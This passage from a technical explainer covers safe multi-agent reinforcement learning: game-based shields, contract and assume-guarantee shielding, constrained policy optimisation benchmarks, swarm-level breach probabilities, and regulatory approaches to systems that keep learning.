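In the game, the agent sets the valve, and an imaginary opponent chooses the flows within the model's limits and tries to break the rule. The shield permits an action only if the agent could still prevent a breach afterwards, whatever the opponent does. It therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because an open valve has to stay open for three seconds and may let in six litres, enough to break the rule if the tank already holds 94. Alshiekh and colleagues also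 prove that the shield never forbids more than it has to, since every blocked action could, in some world consistent with the model, lead to a breach that no later action could rule out.

### A corridor with a passing bay

A smaller example shows how the computer solves such a game. A corridor has five cells in a row, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. Cell 1 is a dead end, and a passing bay opens off cell 3. A learning robot can stay still, move one cell left or right, or move between cell 3 and the bay. A cart that the robot does not control comes from the right, and on each turn it either stays still or moves one cell left. The robot and the cart move at the same time, and they must never share a cell or swap cells.

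In position (2,4), the robot is in cell 2 and the cart is in cell 4. The robot has six possible places and the cart has five, which makes 30 positions. Five of them break the rule because the robot and cart are in the same cell. The algorithm starts with the other 25 and repeatedly deletes every position from which no action is sure to lead to a remaining position.

In 15 of the 25 positions, the robot is in the bay or the cart has already passed it. The robot can then stay put forever, so the algorithm never deletes these positions. In the other ten, the robot is to the left of the cart.

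| Round | Deleted | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,2) | The cart may stay in cell 2 or enter cell 1, so the robot cannot be sure of avoiding it in either cell. |
| 2 | (1,3), (2,3) | The cart may move to cell 2. The robot is then in cell 1, which gives the deleted position (1,2), or it has collided. |
| 3 | (1,4), (2,4) | The cart may move to cell 3. The robot is then in cell 1 or 2, and round 2 deleted both positions, or it has collided. |
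| 4 | (1,5) | The cart may move to cell 4, which gives (1,4) or (2,4). |
| 5 | None | Nothing changes, so the algorithm stops. |

W₀ is the set of all states that obey the rule, and Wₖ₊₁ consists of the states in Wₖ that have at least one action whose possible outcomes are all in Wₖ. The set can only shrink and the number of states is finite, so the process must end. The final set, which game theorists call the winning region, has 19 positions here.

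The shield permits an action if every possible outcome lies in the winning region. At (2,5) the only permitted action is to move right to cell 3. At (3,5) the robot may wait or enter the bay, and at (3,4) it has to enter the bay. It may come out once the cart has reached cell 2.

At (1,5), three empty cells separate the robot from the cart, but the cart can still force a collision within four turns. No shield can protect a robot that starts there, so the calculation also shows designers which starting positions to avoid. The shield does not get the robot to its destination, because a robot that stays in the bay forever still obeys the rule. The reward has to give the robot a reason to leave.

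### Offering safe actions or correcting the chosen one

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses. A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, and the learning algorithm trains as if the other actions did not exist. A *post-posed* shield corrects the chosen action, as the Robotarium's filter does, so it also works on a policy that has already been trained.

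With a post-posed shield, designers must decide what the agent should learn from an action it chose but did not carry out. Suppose the policy chooses to stay at (2,5), the shield moves the robot right instead, and the move earns 5 points. The training procedure credits "right" with the 5 points. It can then either penalize "stay" or credit it with the same 5 points, since choosing "stay" led to them.

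If both actions earn 5 points, the reward doesn't favor the safe one, and the policy may settle on "stay". With a penalty, the policy will usually learn to avoid "stay", but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that it may still contain other unsafe choices. They conclude that the shield has to remain active after training in both cases. A preemptive shield creates a similar problem. The robot has never tried to stay at (2,5), so its estimate of the value of staying may be no better than the arbitrary number it started with. If someone removes the shield, the robot may stay and the cart may move to cell 4, which would put the robot in a losing position.

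Penalising blocked actions can also make the policy worse at its task. In one simulation, a robot had to visit two regions of a 15-by-9 grid while another agent circled the centre. Alshiekh and colleagues let some versions of the robot submit three actions in order of preference, and the shield carried out the first safe one. Only the version with three choices and no penalty found the best route. This is one result on one small map, but it suggests penalising blocked actions only if the policy may one day have to run without its shield.

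In all four test domains, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones and often learned faster. A simulated car without a shield still hit walls at the end of training, while the shielded car never hit one. In the video game *Seaquest*, the shield made no difference to the score. For the grid worlds, the researchers gave the shield an exact model, which designers of a real robot would not have.

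Agents may not always need to train behind the shield. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, trained two agents to reach targets on a 3-by-3 grid. The two most successful groups were agents that trained behind a permissive shield and agents that received it only after training. Neither group collided while shielded. On a larger map, a policy trained without the shield might propose blocked actions much more often.

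### One shield for all agents

In the corridor, only one of the two vehicles was learning, and the shield treated the other as an opponent. If both learn and obey the shield, it can coordinate them. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) describes a central shield that receives every agent's chosen action before anyone moves. If the combination is unsafe, the shield changes as few agents' actions as possible and penalises the agents it corrected.

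The researchers first tested whether a penalty for collisions would be enough alone. Pairs of agents had to cross four small maps, and the researchers kept increasing the penalty. Agents using a simple learning method still collided, and they took longer to arrive. On two of the maps, some agents stopped trying to reach their targets because moving at all risked the penalty.

A better learning algorithm, which takes account of the other agent only where the two might conflict, still averaged between 0.2 and 0.9 collisions per map in the evaluation. With a central shield there were none. The agents also arrived sooner on three of the four maps:

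| Map | Fewest possible steps | No shield | Central shield | Factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 5 | 8.7 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Pentagon | 10 | 11.0 | 12.1 | 13.2 |
| MIT | 18 | 42.9 | 28.4 | 30.0 |
| SUNY | 10 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 14.0 |

These maps had only two agents each, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a central shield for more agents. Ten agents on 100 cells have up to 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, joint states. A computer that checked a billion states per second would need about 3,000 years to check them all once, and the algorithm may have to do so many times. If each agent has five possible moves, each state also has almost ten million joint actions.

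A central shield also needs communication on every turn, since each agent must wait for the shield's response. If the link fails, the agents need a fallback action that is safe without the shield.

### Shields for parts of the map

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues therefore also divided the map into blocks and computed a separate shield for each, which they call factored shielding. A block's shield supervises whichever agents are inside it. An agent must request to cross into the next block, and it stays where it is unless both blocks' shields allow the move. Because the request may be refused, a shield cannot let a second agent into a cell that the first has only requested to leave.

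Waiting at the borders makes the agents somewhat slower than under a central shield (last column of the table), but the method can handle more agents. In two further simulations, four agents had to reach targets in an open space while avoiding each other. Over 20,000 training episodes, unshielded agents collided about 207 times in one layout and 14,419 times in the other, while shielded agents never collided. In the second layout, shielding reduced the agents' reward.

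Each block's shield still has to cover every combination of agents that might be inside, so a swarm that crowds into one block brings back the original problem. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) point out in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* that factoring saves little unless very few agents ever interact. Later "dynamic" shields merge when agents approach each other, but Brorholt and colleagues note that these look only a fixed number of steps ahead. An agent could therefore enter a dead end longer than the lookahead.

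### Why a shared shield does not split neatly

An agent that cannot communicate needs its own shield. Suppose two robots stand on either side of an empty cell. Each can wait or enter, and the only unsafe combination is for both to enter. A central shield can permit the other three combinations. Separate shields cannot permit all three, because each would have to allow its own robot to enter, and then both might enter at once. If each shield permits only actions that are safe whatever the other robot does, both robots have to wait forever.

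*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses an abstract version of this case. It also describes an earlier method by Melcer and colleagues, which starts from one safe joint action and adds options for each agent as long as every combination remains safe. For the two robots, this method could allow the first to wait or enter, but the second only to wait. This is safe, but if the second robot is carrying the urgent parcel, the method may have removed the best solution.

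Limited sight makes the problem harder. Yang and Yoshida build local shields for agents that see only part of the map and cannot communicate. Each shield lists all the situations that fit what its agent has observed, and permits only actions that are safe in all of them. In their extreme example, two agents see nothing, so a shield that reacts only to the current observation is useless because the observation never changes. But if the starting position is known, the designers can give both shields the same timetable of safe positions, and each agent only has to count turns.

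They tested the shields on agents that picked at random among the permitted actions. On a 4-by-4 grid with nine obstacles, two unshielded agents collided in 73 percent of runs. No shielded agents collided, but success depended strongly on how far they could see:

| Shield and range of sight | Both reached their targets | Shield had no safe action to offer |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive shield, two cells | 93% | 0% |
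| Permissive shield, one cell | 91% | 0% |
| Permissive shield, none | 30% | 33% |
| Cautious shield, two cells | 5% | 0% |

The cautious shield usually kept the agents where they were. The permissive one let them move, but blind agents often reached a point where no action was safe in every situation on the list. With three agents that could see one cell, this happened in 41 percent of runs. Yang and Yoshida count these cases separately from collisions, but a real robot would still have to do something, and the shield does not specify what.

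Their rule also forbids agents only from ending a turn in the same cell. Two agents facing each other could swap cells without breaking the rule, though in a real corridor they would crash. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues do forbid swaps in their one-lane example, but they had to write that into the formula, because a shield enforces only what its designers specify.

### Promises in a fixed order

Agents with separate shields can do better if each can rely on guarantees about how the others will behave. Brorholt and colleagues study a line of cars in which each car must stay less than 200 metres behind the one ahead without touching it. A human or some other outside influence drives the lead car. Once per second, each of the other cars chooses to brake, coast or accelerate.

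No shield that monitors only the gap in front exists for any follower except the last in line. The car behind a middle car may run into it, and in this model both cars then stop. The middle car then cannot keep its distance from the car in front, which may drive away or reverse into it. No action by the middle car can rule this out, so the algorithm deletes every state.

The solution is to let each car assume that the car behind will not hit it. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning and write ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩ for "if A holds, component C guarantees G". With three followers, numbered from the back, and the lead car as car 4, the argument has three premises:

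1. ⟨no assumption⟩ car 1 ⟨car 1 keeps its distance from car 2⟩
2. ⟨car 1 keeps its promise⟩ car 2 ⟨car 2 keeps its distance from car 3⟩
3. ⟨cars 1 and 2 keep their promises⟩ car 3 ⟨car 3 keeps its distance from car 4⟩

The first premise holds unconditionally, because nobody drives behind car 1. This satisfies the second premise's assumption, so car 2 also keeps its distance. That in turn satisfies the third premise's assumption, so no car in the line hits another. Each guarantee depends only on earlier ones, so the argument is not circular. The cars do not have to communicate while driving, because the designers assigned each car's responsibilities when they computed the shields.

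Computing a separate shield for each car takes far less time than computing one central shield. For a platoon with two followers, Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing a central shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3 percent complete. They then made the problem smaller by cutting the maximum gap from 200 to 50 metres. At that size, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. For the full 200 metres, one car's shield took 6.5 seconds. All followers face the same task, so the researchers could copy that shield to the nine followers in a platoon of ten.

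The promises also make learning easier, because each car's situation then depends only on the car in front. Brorholt and colleagues could therefore train the cars one at a time from the front of the line to the back, the reverse of the order in which the promises depend on each other. Each car trained behind one whose policy was already fixed, which avoids the usual problem of learning while other agents are also learning. They measured the total gap between cars over 100 seconds, where lower is better. The nine policies scored about 26,400, compared with 71,900 for random driving. A single policy controlling all nine cars hardly beat random driving.

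The method requires the promises to be ordered so that each depends only on earlier ones, and someone has to think of suitable promises. Brorholt and colleagues call this an art and leave automating it to later work.

### Promises that depend on each other

Often there is no natural order. The two robots beside the empty cell are in identical positions, and each one's guarantee would depend on the other's behavior. Suppose robot 1 guarantees never to enter if robot 2 never enters, and robot 2 guarantees the same about robot 1. If both enter at once, they collide, but neither has broken its guarantee, because each guarantee applies only if the other robot stays out. The two guarantees together therefore don't ensure that neither robot enters.

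Adalat and colleagues avoid this error by checking all the promises together, turn by turn. They call a set of promises, one per agent, a contract. Their algorithm works as it did in the corridor example, but each state also records whether any promise has been broken. The algorithm keeps a state only if it can give each agent a non-empty list of actions such that every combination of listed actions leads to another state it keeps.

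The proof is by induction over time. The group starts in a surviving state. If it is in a surviving state on one turn and every agent picks from its list, it will be in a surviving state on the next turn, whatever else happens within the model. The group therefore never leaves the surviving states. Every promise holds in those states, and together the promises imply the rule for the whole group. The reasoning is no longer circular because on each turn the agents rely only on promises kept up to that point. In the simplest contract for the two robots, robot 2 always waits and robot 1 is free to enter. Another contract could reverse the roles.

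In one of their simulations, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third, the runner, passes through on its way to a goal. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Without a contract, the other agents could step off their plates at any moment, so the runner's shield keeps it away from the doors. The shield lets the runner through if a contract commits both agents to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal.

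In three of the six environments, including this one, no set of ordinary local shields could enforce the chosen rule. In the other three, agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with ordinary local shields, and came close to a comparison group under central control. The program found the contracts by trying candidates before training. In the car platoon, it considered 12,001 candidates and certified 22. The environments had only two or three learning agents each, so it is unclear whether such a search would work for a large swarm.

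The agents also learn which contract to use. They train under one for several episodes, compare the rewards and then may switch to another. Learning can therefore change each agent's limits, which would normally be a warning sign, but the agents can only choose from contracts that passed the check beforehand. They can also only switch between episodes, when all agents return to a certified starting position. They must all switch together, because different contracts might allow two robots to enter at the same time.

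### One defector or one wrong assumption

The proofs hold only if the agents keep every promise the proofs rely on. Suppose the cart in the corridor also has a shield and promises to stand still whenever the robot is to its left. The robot can then always stay put safely, so the algorithm deletes none of the 25 positions, and (1,5) becomes an acceptable start. If the cart breaks its promise there, the robot's shield has no action that guarantees safety. A designer who does not trust the cart to keep its promise has to exclude six positions that would be safe if it did.

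When one agent breaks its guarantee, the structure of the proof determines which other guarantees still hold. In a line of cars, if the follower nearest the lead car breaks its guarantee, the guarantees for the cars behind it still hold because none of them relied on it. If the rearmost car breaks its guarantee, the proof no longer covers any of the followers, because all the other guarantees depend directly or indirectly on that one. In a circular contract, it does not matter which agent breaks its guarantee. A single action outside an agent's list can take the whole group out of the surviving states, and the shields of Adalat and colleagues are defined only in those states. The other agents may still avoid an accident, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

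A modelling error can have the same effect even when every agent behaves as promised. Suppose the corridor floor is wet and the cart sometimes slides two cells in one turn. At (3,5) the shield lets the robot wait, and the cart slides into the robot. The designers can add the slide to the model and run the algorithm again, but a model that allows for more accidents leaves the robot fewer safe starting positions and fewer permitted actions. Of the ten positions with the robot to the left of the cart, only (3,4) and (3,5) remain safe, and in both the robot has to enter the bay at once.

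Alshiekh and colleagues build their game so that the agent wins automatically if something happens that the model excludes. Otherwise, the shield would have to guard against events that the designers had ruled out. But after such an event, the shield need not block any action, so designers who want the agent to stop at that point have to add that fallback themselves. Copying a shield also copies any error in its model. If the model overstates how well the cars brake, all nine followers in the platoon have the same fault.

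## Limits trained into the policy, and rules that stop learning before use

A shield needs a model of everything that could affect whether the rule is broken, and a barrier function needs a formula for the safe states. Engineers may have neither for a walking robot with many joints, but they can still train a limit into the policy. During training, a second signal counts breaches alongside the reward, and the algorithm searches for policies that earn a high reward with few breaches. After training, the policy runs without a separate check on its actions.

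*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) extended this approach from single agents to groups. Its experiments used simulated robots whose joints were divided among separate learners. In one task, two agents each control four joints of a four-legged robot called Ant, which has to run down a corridor without coming close to the walls. Neither agent alone can keep the robot away from the walls.

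### A budget for breaches

The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The constrained version adds a cost c for each step, such as 1 when the robot is too close to a wall and 0 otherwise, and a budget d. The learner has to find a policy that solves

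maximise E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

subject to E[c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …] ≤ d

where E is the average over all the ways an episode can unfold and γ again makes later steps count for less. For groups, Gu and colleagues use a constrained Markov game, in which all agents share one reward but each has its own costs and budgets. An agent's action affects only its own cost at that moment, but it can raise the others' costs later. Their example is a car that runs a red light. It may not immediately put other cars at risk of hitting pedestrians, but the traffic it causes can do so soon afterwards.

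One way to solve such a problem is to put a price λ on cost, which mathematicians call a Lagrange multiplier. The policy then maximises

reward − λ(cost − d)

and the training procedure adjusts the price after each round:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(measured cost − d))

where α is a small step size. The price rises while the agents exceed the budget and falls while they are below it. This differs from the fixed penalty in the hospital example only in that the designers choose the budget and the procedure finds the penalty.

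Suppose again that the shortcut over the hospital earns a drone 12 extra points, and that the budget allows 0.01 entries per flight on average. The best policy always takes the shortcut if the penalty per entry is below 12 points, and never takes it if the penalty is above 12. The penalty therefore settles near 12, and the best policy within the budget takes the shortcut on one flight in a hundred. If breaches earn extra points, the best policy uses the whole budget, so these entries are part of the solution and not errors in learning.

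### Small steps for several learners

A learning algorithm estimates the effect of a new policy from data it collected with the old one. The estimate is reliable only if the two policies are similar, so many algorithms limit each update to a "trust region" around the old policy. They usually measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if both policies choose every action with the same probability and grows as the policies become less similar. If a drone's chance of taking the shortcut rises from 1 to 2.6 percent, for example, the divergence is about 0.0065.

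When several agents learn at once, each may make a small change that is safe alone, while the changes together exceed a budget. Gu and colleagues therefore update the agents one at a time, in random order. Each agent looks for the change that most improves the shared reward, given the new policies of the agents that have already updated. It must keep its own estimated cost within budget, and its change must be small enough not to push any other agent over budget. The proof that this works uses the inequality

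new cost ≤ old cost + estimated change + ν × (sum of all agents' policy changes)

where ν = 4γA/(1 − γ)² and A is the most by which a single action can raise or lower the agent's expected cost relative to its policy's average. The last term covers errors in the estimate, including those that come from the other agents' updates. If the agents start within their budgets and every update keeps the right-hand side within them, no agent ever exceeds its budget. Gu and colleagues also prove that the reward never falls.

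The theorem requires very small updates. With γ = 0.99, as in the experiments, and A = 1, ν is 39,600. If an agent has one unit of its budget to spare, all agents' policy changes can then total at most 1/39,600, or about 0.000025. The practical version of the algorithm, MACPO, allowed each agent a change of 0.0065 per update on the walking robots, more than 250 times that total.

MACPO also limits the average divergence over all states, whereas the theorem limits the largest divergence in any state. The difference matters most for rare states. If a state comes up once in 1,000 steps and the policy changes nowhere else, an average limit of 0.0065 allows an update that raises the chance of a forbidden action in that state from 1 to 99 percent. The separate cost estimate should catch such a change, but it comes from a sample that may include few visits to that state.

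When no update within the trust region satisfies the budget, MACPO takes a recovery step that reduces cost and ignores reward. This fallback exists only during training, and the finished policy has no equivalent when it chooses actions. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), which uses MACPO as a baseline, points out that the practical method has no guarantee for every run because of sampling errors and approximations.

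Gu and colleagues also present MAPPO-Lagrangian, which penalizes going over the budget instead of solving for an update that stays within it. They call MACPO's approach "hard" and MAPPO-Lagrangian's "soft", based on how strictly each update respects the budget. Both limits are soft in the sense used here, because nothing checks the robot's actions after training.

### Results on simulated robots

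In the Ant task, the simulator recorded a cost of 1 for every step in which the robot was less than 1.8 metres from a wall or had fallen over. A two-legged robot called HalfCheetah had to stay at least 9 metres from moving bombs. The cost limits were 0.2 for Ant and 5 for HalfCheetah, in episodes of 1,000 steps. Gu and colleagues report that both of their methods started with unsafe policies and soon reduced the cost to zero or almost zero on every task. Three methods without constraints kept breaching the limits. One of them, HAPPO, earned at least as much reward as either constrained method on every task.

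MACPO did less well on a later benchmark, *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). In some of its tasks, a robot earns more reward by running faster but incurs a cost when it breaks a speed limit. The cost budget was 25 per episode. The table gives rewards as a percentage of those earned by MAPPO, an unconstrained method, and costs as a multiple of the budget, so a cost above 1 exceeds the budget.

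| Robot and agents | MAPPO cost | MAPPO-Lagrangian reward | MAPPO-Lagrangian cost | MACPO reward | MACPO cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 2 agents | 35.76 | 57% | 0.00 | 51% | 0.14 |
| HalfCheetah, 2 agents | 39.02 | 35% | 0.01 | 49% | 1.28 |
| Hopper, 3 agents | 22.58 | 47% | 0.00 | 22% | 1.03 |
| Humanoid, 2 agents | 6.34 | 54% | 0.84 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Walker, 2 agents | 22.99 | 60% | 0.01 | 27% | 1.21 |

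MACPO, the method designed to follow the theorem more closely, exceeded the budget on four of these five tasks, while the simpler price method stayed within it on all five. The benchmark shares an author with the MACPO paper, so a biased or careless test is unlikely to explain MACPO's result. Both methods still removed most of the breaches that unconstrained learning produced. On Ant, the unconstrained cost was almost 36 times the budget, which means the robot was speeding for most of the episode.

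Newer methods earn more reward under the same kind of budget. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (2024) presents one that earned much more than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian while keeping to the limits at least as well. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, let the agents learn a simulator of their world and then train mostly inside it. Their method, CA-MAMBA, needs far fewer steps in the real system, or in the benchmark that stands in for it. After one million such steps and with a budget of 25, the average rewards and costs were:

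| Robot and agents | MACPO reward | MACPO cost | MAPPO-Lagrangian reward | MAPPO-Lagrangian cost | CA-MAMBA reward | CA-MAMBA cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 2 agents | 268 | 0.2 | 439 | 0.1 | 1,836 | 17.4 |
| Ant, 4 agents | 374 | 0.3 | 562 | 0.3 | 1,574 | 0.5 |
| HalfCheetah, 2 agents | 207 | 0.0 | 791 | 0.2 | 2,527 | 16.6 |

The two older methods have almost no cost here because their robots had hardly learned to move. A robot that stands still never breaks a speed limit, so a policy's low cost is hard to interpret without its reward. With ten times as many training steps, MAPPO-Lagrangian overtook CA-MAMBA in reward on one of the three robots.

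Shmueli and Shperberg also tried a limit of zero casualties in battles from the video game StarCraft between two teams of eight soldiers. CA-MAMBA won 95 percent of the battles but lost about two soldiers in each. When they fixed the penalty for casualties at roughly ten times its learned value, the agents avoided combat and won no battles. Across the maps they tested, no method met a zero-casualty limit within the 100,000 steps that CA-MAMBA used.

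Training inside a learned simulator adds another source of error. The simulator underestimated the agents' real cost in 17 of the 18 runs that Shmueli and Shperberg checked, by about a third on two tasks. They therefore set the penalty weight from the cost of real episodes. This corrects a weight that is too low, but it cannot help if the simulator fails to detect an unsafe action at all. The weight then keeps rising, but the policy gets no information about which action to avoid.

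### What an average leaves open

An average budget of 25 speeding steps per 1,000-step episode allows the robot to speed for 25 steps in every episode, or for all 1,000 steps in one episode out of 40 and never in the others. Shmueli and Shperberg show that, under certain conditions, their method's long-run average cost meets the budget, but they note that this does not limit how many episodes contain a breach.

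Discounting can weaken the limit further. If γ is 0.99, a breach at step 500 counts for less than one percent of a breach at the start. Gu and colleagues' formula discounts the budget this way, while Shmueli and Shperberg count every step of the episode equally.

Agents trained with a budget of zero can still violate a constraint, even though meeting that budget on average would require every episode to be free of violations. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) tested ten existing single-agent methods with a budget of zero, along with a new method, and measured the share of episodes without any violation. On the four hardest tasks, where a robot had to reach targets or push a box among hazards, no method exceeded 93 percent. On one of these tasks, CPO, the single-agent method that MACPO extends, had no violations in 86 percent of episodes but earned a negative reward. The new method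 earned a positive reward on the same task, with 68 percent of episodes free of violations.

Wagner and colleagues suggest that breaches are too rare in the training data, and the estimates too noisy, for any of these methods to eliminate breaches entirely. With a budget of zero, the penalty method can raise its penalty but never lower it, because measured cost can't be below zero. A penalty that starts too high therefore stays too high. Raising the budget to 15 made the older methods much less safe on the easier tasks without earning them much more reward. Wagner and colleagues recommend deploying their policies with additional safeguards.

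A policy that stays within its cost limit throughout training may still exceed it elsewhere, because the average cost covers only the situations that came up in training. In one of Shmueli and Shperberg's tests, agents trained with messages from each other had to act without them. HalfCheetah's average cost rose from 16.6 to 64.4, against a budget of 25, while costs in the two versions of Ant hardly changed. HalfCheetah's three runs varied so widely that a single bad run may explain the increase, but designers still need to know about such a run before they deploy many copies of a policy.

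### A thousand agents and one breach

A much smaller budget gives a more useful guarantee. If each breach costs 1 and later steps count in full, the probability of any breach cannot exceed the expected cost. A budget of 0.001 therefore means an agent breaches the limit on no more than one mission in a thousand, provided training achieved the budget and the missions resemble those in training.

For a single agent, that may be acceptable. If 1,000 agents fly and each has an independent 0.001 chance of a breach, the probability of at least one breach per mission is

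1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or about 63 percent. To reduce the group's probability to 0.1 percent, each agent needs a probability p for which

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.001

which gives about one in a million. Even then, if the group flies one mission a day, the chance of at least one breach reaches 63 percent again after 1,000 days.

A developer who wants 95 percent confidence that an agent's breach rate is below one in a million needs about three million test missions without a breach. An agent with a true rate of one in a million would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing that test. Only a simulator can provide so many missions, so the result depends on how well the simulator matches the real world.

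The calculation also assumes that the agents fail independently, which is doubtful if they all run copies of the same policy. Suppose that low sun causes the policy to breach the limit, and that all 1,000 agents encounter it together on one mission in a thousand. Each agent still has a breach probability of 0.001 per mission. The chance of at least one breach per mission falls from 63 percent to 0.1 percent, but all 1,000 agents breach the limit at once when it happens.

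The average is one breach per mission in both cases, but which is worse depends on the harm. If a single drone over the hospital is enough to cause an accident, independent failures are worse, because they lead to a breach on most missions. If the hospital can cope with up to ten drones, the shared failure is worse. The chance that more than ten enter on the same mission is one in a thousand with the shared failure and about one in a hundred million with independent failures. Testing drones one at a time cannot distinguish the two cases, because each drone has the same breach rate in both.

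Real groups probably lie in between. If half of each agent's breach probability comes from a cause shared by all agents and half from independent causes, the chance of at least one breach is about 39 percent, and the chance that all 1,000 agents breach is one in 2,000. Training different policies for different agents might reduce the shared part, but policies trained on the same data may still fail in the same situations.

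### When learning continues

Further training can erase a trained limit, as in the hospital example, and the early signs are easy to miss. Suppose a drone takes the shortcut on only 1 percent of flights and continues learning after the cost drops out of its reward. The shortcut still earns 12 extra points. A standard learning rule with a step size of 0.1 raises the log-odds of taking the shortcut, on average, by

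0.1 × 12 × p(1 − p)

per update, where p is the current probability. After 40 updates, p is still only about 2 percent, and an inspector might conclude that the limit is holding. After a little over 90 updates, it reaches 50 percent, and after about 180 it reaches 99 percent. The change is slow at first because a drone that rarely takes the shortcut rarely experiences the reward for it.

The obvious remedy is to keep the cost signal on during service, but this is hard because a real drone, unlike a simulator, may have no reliable way to detect entries into the zone. A penalty that was right in training can also become too low. If customers start paying more for fast deliveries and the shortcut's value rises from 12 points to 15, a penalty of 12 no longer deters the drone.

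Learning under a budget also does not guarantee that every intermediate policy meets it. In Shmueli and Shperberg's tests on the two-agent Ant, the average cost was 83 after 800,000 steps, more than three times the budget, but fell to 17.4 by one million. Real robots trained this way could therefore exceed the budget at some points in training and meet it at others.

A limit trained into a fixed policy can fail because other agents keep learning. Suppose drone A has a fixed policy and crosses a junction where, on one mission in 100, another company's drone B is approaching. A learned in training to expect B to give way, which B fails to do in one encounter in 1,000, so the probability of a collision is one in 100,000 per mission. B's owner later retrains it to fly faster, and it now fails to give way in one encounter in ten. A's collision rate rises to one in 1,000 missions. If 1,000 drones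 like A each fly one mission and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one collision rises from about 1 percent to 63 percent.

The proof by Gu and colleagues does not cover this case. It accounts for changes in other agents' policies only because all the agents follow the same procedure and each update allows for the others' budgets. Drone B's owner has no reason to follow that procedure and may not know A's budget.

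### Freezing a policy or approving its changes in advance

Regulators have generally responded by controlling when a system can learn. They either require makers to fix the learned parameters before approval or ask them to describe future changes.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has taken the first approach. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning guidance dates to March 2024 (Waller, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*). The guidance covers offline learning, in which the model is frozen at the time of approval. It accepts supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning in the strict sense. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning or any system that keeps learning in service. A policy trained with MACPO would therefore fall outside the guidance even if its maker froze it.

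The same paper covers only systems that assist people or work in a team with them. A swarm that acts without human involvement would belong to a higher level of automation. Waller lists advanced automation among the subjects EASA is still exploring in a phase running from 2024 to 2027.

According to EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the agency has begun to turn this guidance into rules, building on the second issue of the concept paper. It published its first proposal in November 2025 and opened a three-month consultation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) quotes the agency's aim of preparing for "AI-based assistance and AI-human teaming", which suggests the proposal keeps the guidance's focus on systems that work with people. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports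 that a second proposal was planned for 2026.

The EU's AI Act, to which EASA's proposal responds, takes the second approach and permits systems that continue to learn. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, whenever someone substantially modifies the system. For systems that continue to learn, a change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider planned it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. An unplanned change can trigger a new assessment if it affects whether the system complies.

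When a system continues to learn, its outputs can become the inputs from which it later learns. Article 15 requires providers to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs reinforce themselves in this way. A delivery swarm could have this problem if its drones avoid a street after one bad flight, collect no more data there and so never learn that the street has become safe.

The Act also requires monitoring after a system goes on sale, and Recital 155, in the Act's preamble, gives systems that continue to learn as a reason. Monitoring is weaker than a limit on learning, because it can only detect a bad change after it has happened. In the example above, the drone's chance of taking the shortcut rose from 2 to 50 percent in about 50 updates, so the monitor would have to detect the breaches and stop the learning within that time.

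The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed pre-approval process for medical devices. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it will make as the software learns and how it will make them (Foley & Lardner, *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*). Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the maker can carry out those changes without a separate authorisation for each. The FDA published its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

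The plan has three main parts: a description of the modifications, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, a maker of software that looks for tumours in scans might plan to retrain it every three months on scans from new hospitals. The protocol could include a test that retraining cannot change, in which the new version must find at least as many tumours as the old one in a set of scans that the maker never uses for training. If the new version fails, the old one stays in use.

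The same method could work for a drone if updates to its route choices are planned and each update is tested by counting entries into forbidden zones. But if the permitted breach rate is one in a million missions, each new version needs about three million simulated missions without a breach. That may be practical four times a year, but hardly if every drone updates itself after every flight, because 1,000 drones would soon have 1,000 different policies to test.

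Pre-approval also covers one maker's product at a time. The owner of drone B in the junction example could follow an approved plan exactly and still make drone A unsafe, unless the tests include other companies' drones. Those drones also change, so a test result may be valid only until another company's next update.

### What a frozen policy can still learn

Freezing keeps the tested policy in service, but a frozen policy does not have to behave the same way every day. Many policies have a memory, which engineers can write as

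action = π(observation, memory)

new memory = f(memory, observation)

Freezing fixes the functions π and f but not the contents of the memory. A drone that follows the fixed rule "try each route once, then use the fastest" still learns which route is fastest. If the shortcut over the hospital is one of the routes, the drone may end up using it every time. Researchers train neural networks to adapt in this way without further changes to their parameters, a method called meta-reinforcement learning.

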